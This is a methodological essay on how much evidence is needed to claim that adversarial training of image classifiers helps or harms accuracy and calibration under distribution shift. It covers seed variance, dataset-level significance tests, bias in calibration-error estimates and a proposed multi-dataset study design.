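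The choice of model can also reverse a result, even when the test set stays the same. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained model was 4.7 points less accurate than a standard network, while the best one in Taori and colleagues' collection was 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. Whether adversarial training improved or worsened calibration on ImageNet also depended on which models were selected.

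### Equal on the original test, unequal after the shift

Some variation comes from the random seed, which researchers don't normally record. This number determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Two networks that differ only in their seed can have the same accuracy on ordinary test data but different accuracy after a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of many equally good solutions the network learns.

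A small invented example shows how it works. A classifier sees two signals, each +1 or −1, which both equal the correct label throughout the training data. It adds them up with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and predicts the sign of the total:

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{sign}(w_1z_1+w_2z_2)$$

Training with one random seed gives a classifier a weight of 0.7 on the first signal and 0.3 on the second, while another seed gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Both classifiers are right every time on ordinary test data, so no test on the original data can tell them apart by accuracy. If the second signal becomes random at a new clinic, the first classifier is still always right because it gives more weight to the first signal. The second classifier follows the random signal and is right only half the time.

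These results on real data fit Wenzel and colleagues' second pattern, in which networks have nearly equal ordinary accuracy but very unequal shifted accuracy. The order of the architectures seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next, which suggests that the ordinary tests were not simply too easy to reveal which networks were better. If they had been, the same architectures should have come out ahead on every shifted dataset.

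Adversarial training may narrow the choice of solutions by ruling out those that small input changes easily break. In the example, it wouldn't help if both signals were equally hard for an attacker to alter. It also adds randomness because its attacks start from random points.

Variation between random seeds makes comparisons between single models unreliable. Suppose accuracy at a new clinic varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one standard and one adversarially trained network would have a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points, even if adversarial training had no effect. Kireev and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it may be much larger on a dataset where several features predict the label equally well.

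## What evidence would support a general claim?

Researchers would need results from many unrelated datasets to show that adversarial training generally helps or generally harms. More test images from the same few datasets wouldn't be enough, because they don't show how much the effect varies between datasets. The best matched comparison on corrupted images covers only two datasets. If those two are treated as a sample of datasets in general, the results are compatible with an average effect anywhere from a loss of 45 percentage points to a gain of 55. The same experiment does give strong evidence for a narrower claim about CIFAR-10.

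### Datasets as the unit of observation

When researchers compare two training methods across datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets, however many images each one contains, as Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, stresses. A simple model shows why. Suppose that the true effect of adversarial training on accuracy varies between datasets with variance τ². A researcher draws k datasets at random and measures the effect on each with n test images. If s² is the variance of the measured effect per test image, the average over the k datasets has a variance of

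$$\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{s^2}{kn}$$

More test images shrink only the second term. For an invented example, let τ be 5 percentage points, and suppose that on 20% of test images one model is right and the other wrong. This makes s about 45 points. The standard error of the average effect, which is the square root of the formula above, is then:

| Datasets | Test images per dataset | Standard error |
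|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 3.55 points |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3.54 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.16 points |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.12 points |

With two datasets, using a hundred times as many images barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 20,000 images over 20 datasets cuts it by two thirds.

Random seeds add a third term, v²/(kr), where r is the number of pairs of networks per dataset and v² is the variance of the effect between pairs. If each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, v² is 8. With 50 pairs in total, the standard error would be about 1.6 points from ten datasets with five seeds each, and about 0.8 points from 50 datasets with one seed each. Some repeated seeds are still worthwhile, because without them nobody can tell whether the effect differs between two datasets or only between two training runs.

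The formula is optimistic in treating datasets as a random sample. Researchers mostly use a few popular ones, and no calculation can show how well those represent the rest.

### What two datasets can show

Kireev and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on ImageNet-100. The average gain is 4.85 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for an average is

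$$\bar d \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the k measured effects and $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier that is large for small samples. Here $s_d$ is 5.6 points, so the standard error is 3.95. With two datasets the multiplier is 12.7, and the interval runs from about −45 to +55 points. The upper end isn't even possible on CIFAR-10, where the standard model got only 25.4% of the corrupted images wrong. The interval is this wide because two numbers give hardly any information about how much the effect varies.

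The next table shows how the interval would narrow if further datasets left the average and the standard deviation unchanged:

| Datasets | 95% interval for the average gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | −45.3 to 55.0 |
| 3 | −9.0 to 18.7 |
| 5 | −2.1 to 11.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 to 9.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 to 7.5 |

It would take eight datasets to rule out an average effect of zero. The interval also assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution. Demšar notes that this assumption matters most when there are too few datasets to test it.

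Even if adversarial training clearly improved accuracy on average, it could still lower accuracy on the next dataset. If the true average effect were a gain of 4.85 points and the effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation (τ) of 5.6, adversarial training would lower accuracy on about one dataset in five. Claiming that it nearly always helps, rather than that it helps on average, therefore requires evidence about τ as well as the average.

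Averaging the gains across datasets may not make sense. Demšar warns that scores from different datasets may not be comparable, and that one extreme result can dominate their average. Expressing the gains as a share of the standard model's errors doesn't bring the two datasets' results any closer, since adversarial training removed about 35% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet-100.

### Counting the datasets that agree

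A sign test avoids averaging. It counts how many datasets show a gain and how many a loss, and asks how often a split at least as uneven would occur if both were equally likely. When all k datasets agree, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

Kireev and colleagues' two gains give p = 0.5. Five datasets that all agree give 0.063, and six give 0.031, so at least six are necessary to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. A single exception raises the requirement to nine datasets:

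| Datasets | Exceptions allowed | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.041 |

In Demšar's table of critical values, five agreements out of five are significant at the 0.05 level. He labels the table two-tailed, but that figure matches a one-sided test, which is suitable only when researchers have ruled out one direction in advance. Published results on adversarial training point both ways, so a two-sided test is the right one.

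The 0.9-point gain on ImageNet-100 counts as a full win here, although it may be due to chance. Demšar defends this practice with an imaginary case in which one method beats another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could not explain all 1,000 wins, yet researchers who counted only significant wins would discard this evidence.

He generally prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also partly accounts for the size of each effect. It ranks the effects from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. This test still needs at least six datasets. But with seven, the result can be significant despite one exception, if that exception is the smallest effect (p = 0.031) or the second smallest (p = 0.047). The sign test needs nine datasets to allow any exception.

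### Datasets that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each dataset provides separate evidence. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images of the same size from the same source, so a result on one is likely to recur on the other. CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of CIFAR-10's test images. If a researcher tests one adversarially trained ImageNet network on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the three results share a training set, a perturbation budget and a random seed, so anything unusual about that network affects all three.

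If the effects on any two datasets have a correlation of ρ, then k datasets are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, as far as the τ² term is concerned. Minderer and colleagues, for instance, measured calibration on what they call 79 ImageNet-scale datasets. Of these, 75 are versions of ImageNet-C, one for each corruption and severity, all made from the same 40,000 photographs. That suits their purpose, which is to compare families of ImageNet models. For a claim about datasets in general, 75 versions with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth about two independent datasets, and with a correlation of 0.2 about five.

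A cautious researcher would therefore average all the results that share a training set and count them as one observation.

### Bias in estimates of calibration error

Calibration research has the further problem that estimates of ECE are biased. Minderer and colleagues describe two biases that work in opposite directions. Cancellation within bins lowers the estimate, while a limited number of test images raises it, because accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance and ECE counts fluctuations in either direction as miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms that the binned estimate can be too high or too low, and that adding bins doesn't always help.

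The upward bias is easy to calculate for a perfectly calibrated model. If it has accuracy a on n test images, divided into M equally full bins, its measured ECE will average up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)M}{n}}$$

even though its true ECE is zero:

| Test images | Bins | Measured ECE at 95% accuracy | Measured ECE at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
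| 10,000 | 100 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 2.1% | 4.2% |

If two models are both perfectly calibrated, the less accurate one still appears worse calibrated when measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so this bias tends to count against it. Minderer and colleagues saw the bias's effect in a set of ResNets after temperature scaling. ECE was almost linearly related to the error rate, but whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the number of bins.

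The bias is far too small to explain the average ECE of 21% among robust CIFAR-10 models. It also shrinks when a model is badly miscalibrated, because chance then reduces a large gap about as often as it increases it. But the bias could easily produce a half-point difference, which is larger than most ECE changes found for text classifiers.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes a correction, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends when testing whether a model is calibrated, because the uncorrected estimate rejects well-calibrated models too often. For ordinary ECE, it works as follows:

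1. Compute ECE in the usual way.
2. For each bin, draw a random accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with the variance that chance would produce in a bin of that size.
3. Recompute ECE from these random accuracies, repeat many times and take the average.
4. Subtract the amount by which this average exceeds the original ECE.

If the original ECE is 4.0% and the simulated average is 4.6%, the corrected value is 3.4%. The correction is approximate and can give slightly negative values for well-calibrated models.

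A larger test set reduces the bias only slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper limit on the total bias that is lowest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of test images. The limit then shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many images.

A study should therefore state its binning method and the number of test images, and report the original and corrected ECE for at least two bin counts. It should also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which needs no bins and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. A confidence interval would help readers judge small differences. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides one for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence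 and accuracy.

#### Scores that need no bins

Proper scores avoid binning. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. One example is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. If a two-class prediction is right 80% of the time, the expected log loss is 0.50 at a confidence of 0.8, 0.64 at 0.95 and 0.55 at 0.65. Log loss also penalizes uninformative predictions. Uniform guesses among ten equally common classes have an ECE of zero but a log loss of 2.30.

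Log loss can't replace ECE, because it also depends heavily on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicts a model's log loss from its error rate, and compared how far each model fell above or below it. A study of adversarial training could do the same to separate the effect on predicted probabilities from the loss of accuracy.

### A design for a general study

The following design would address most of the weaknesses of the published comparisons:

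1. Define the kind of data that the claim is about, and choose at least 12 unrelated datasets of that kind before training anything.
2. On each dataset, train standard and adversarially trained networks in matched pairs, with the same architecture, training data, augmentation and number of passes. Use about five random seeds.
3. Train with the same range of budgets on every dataset, adjusted for image size, and publish the results for all of them.
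4. Test every network on clean images and on several shifts of each kind: corruptions, newly collected images and broken spurious correlations.
5. Measure raw and relative accuracy, ECE before and after temperature scaling, log loss, and how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones.
6. Average the results within each dataset, separately for each kind of shift, and only then compare across datasets.

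Measuring ECE both before and after temperature scaling matters because underconfident models can look robust to shift when they aren't. In Minderer and colleagues' tests, one family of EfficientNets was underconfident on clean images, and its calibration appeared to improve as the corruption got worse. After temperature scaling on clean images, its calibration got worse with corruption, as every other family's did. They also trained networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before scaling, some smoothing gave the best calibration, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the network without smoothing was best calibrated at every severity. Adversarial training also lowers confidence, so its apparent benefits under shift need the same check.

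Researchers should choose the temperature using images they use for nothing else in the study. Kireev and colleagues chose theirs to minimise ECE on the clean test images, and the corrupted images were made from those same images.

#### Several budgets mean several tests

A researcher who tries four budgets has four chances to find a significant result by luck. Demšar recommends comparing each new method only with the control, here standard training, and tightening the significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. In Holm's procedure, the smallest of four p-values must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.008, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, only the first budget passes, because 0.020 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.017. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) covers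 the case where researchers also compare the budgets with one another.

The stricter threshold requires more datasets. In a sign test, seven datasets that all agree give p = 0.016, which no longer meets the threshold for the first of four budgets, but eight give p = 0.008, which does. Alternatively, researchers could decide in advance on one rule for choosing the budget, such as the largest that lowers clean accuracy on held-out data by no more than one point, and test only the networks it selects.

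#### What it would cost

A study with twelve datasets and five seeds would need 300 networks if it trained one standard network and four adversarial ones, each with a different perturbation budget, for every dataset and seed. Kireev and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 took 3.9 hours with standard training and 5.8 hours with single-step adversarial training, on one GPU of a 2017 model. At that rate, the whole study would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or nine days on eight such GPUs. Training would take longer with larger budgets, which need attacks with more steps, and with larger networks, but a university group could run a general study of small networks.

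### Calibration under shift on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues have already run a study of this breadth for other ways of improving calibration. Their eight tasks cover everyday objects, wildlife, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue samples and a mixture of photographs and drawings. The shifts include new scanners, staining methods, places and populations. On each task they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned several large pretrained models, using the same five loss functions for both. They kept settings such as the strength of label smoothing fixed across tasks, because a developer can't tune them on shifted data before it arrives.

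This breadth made it possible to tell which results hold widely. For networks trained from scratch, recalibration with a small number of unrelated images gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, which would give p = 0.008 in a sign test. Two of the datasets are drawn from ImageNet, but counting them as one would still give p = 0.016.

Density-Aware Calibration was much less consistent. It adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the network's internal representation of that image is from those of familiar images. It substantially improved calibration on the mammograms, worsened it on the tissue samples when combined with two of the recalibration methods, and had little effect on several other datasets. Researchers who tested it only on the mammograms could have recommended it for general use.

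Their significance tests are less convincing than their coverage. The tests treat each combination of architecture and dataset as a separate observation, which gives 48 observations from eight datasets. Six architectures trained on the same images aren't independent evidence about datasets in general, so the tests probably make some differences look more certain than they are. Averaging over architectures first would have left eight observations, enough to support the result that holds on all eight datasets.

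The study's code is public, and adding adversarial training to it may be the easiest way to get a broad answer. Each budget would require training 48 more networks, one for each combination of architecture and task.

### Too little evidence, or evidence of no effect?

An interval from −45 to +55 points leaves open both a large benefit and serious harm, so it doesn't show that adversarial training has no general effect. Demšar gives a similar warning about an algorithm that didn't differ significantly from either the better or the worse of two groups. He argues that it would be nonsense to conclude that the algorithm belonged to both, because the data were "not sufficient to reach any conclusion".

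Small studies often miss real effects. Suppose that adversarial training helps on 80% of datasets. A study of six datasets would reach significance only if all six showed a gain, and the chance of that is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With 20 datasets, at least 15 must show a gain, which would happen about 80% of the time.

To show no important average effect, researchers first have to decide the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that range. Suppose they choose one point in either direction and measure an average of exactly zero. If effects vary between datasets by 5.6 points, as in the two results from Kireev and colleagues, they would need more than 120 datasets. If effects vary by only one point, they would need seven.

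Even if the average effect across datasets were zero, the effects on individual datasets could be large. For example, adversarial training might raise accuracy by five points on half of all datasets and lower it by five on the other half. A developer would need to know which half their own data belonged to.

### Claims that state their conditions

A claim about one dataset doesn't have to allow for variation between datasets, so the τ² term disappears from the formula. Take the claim that ℓ2 adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 raises a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The measured gain is 8.8 points. Suppose again that the two networks disagree on 20% of images, and that each one's accuracy varies across seeds by the 0.2 points that Kireev and colleagues found for a related method. The standard error is then

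$$\sqrt{\frac{45^2}{10{,}000}+2\times0.2^2}\approx0.53$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 7.8 to 9.8 points. The same measurement that says almost nothing about datasets in general leaves little doubt about this one.

A general claim is useful only if it specifies at least the norm and budget, the kind of shift, the kind of data and the score, because changing any of these can reverse the result. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, a budget that raises average accuracy lowers accuracy on fog, and a budget ten times as large lowers the average.

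A claim can cover a well-defined group of datasets, such as small photographs with noise, rather than one dataset or all of them. If choosing the right group cut the standard deviation between datasets from 5.6 to 2.8 points, an average gain of 4.85 points across four datasets, instead of eight, would be enough to rule out an average gain of zero. Researchers have to define the group before they see the results, because any of the many differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 would seem to explain the two gains perfectly.

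The hospital team needs this intermediate kind of claim, about one type of scan, one budget and the clinics where it will use the classifier. Demšar gives databases for a single disease from different institutions as a case where averaging across datasets does make sense. For this claim, each clinic is one observation. The standard split of Camelyon17, which Roschewitz and colleagues used for their tissue samples, has about 120,000 shifted test images, but they come from only two hospitals. The team would learn more about new clinics from a thousand labelled scans at each of nine clinics. If the hardened classifier did better than the old one at eight of the nine, the sign test would give p = 0.039.
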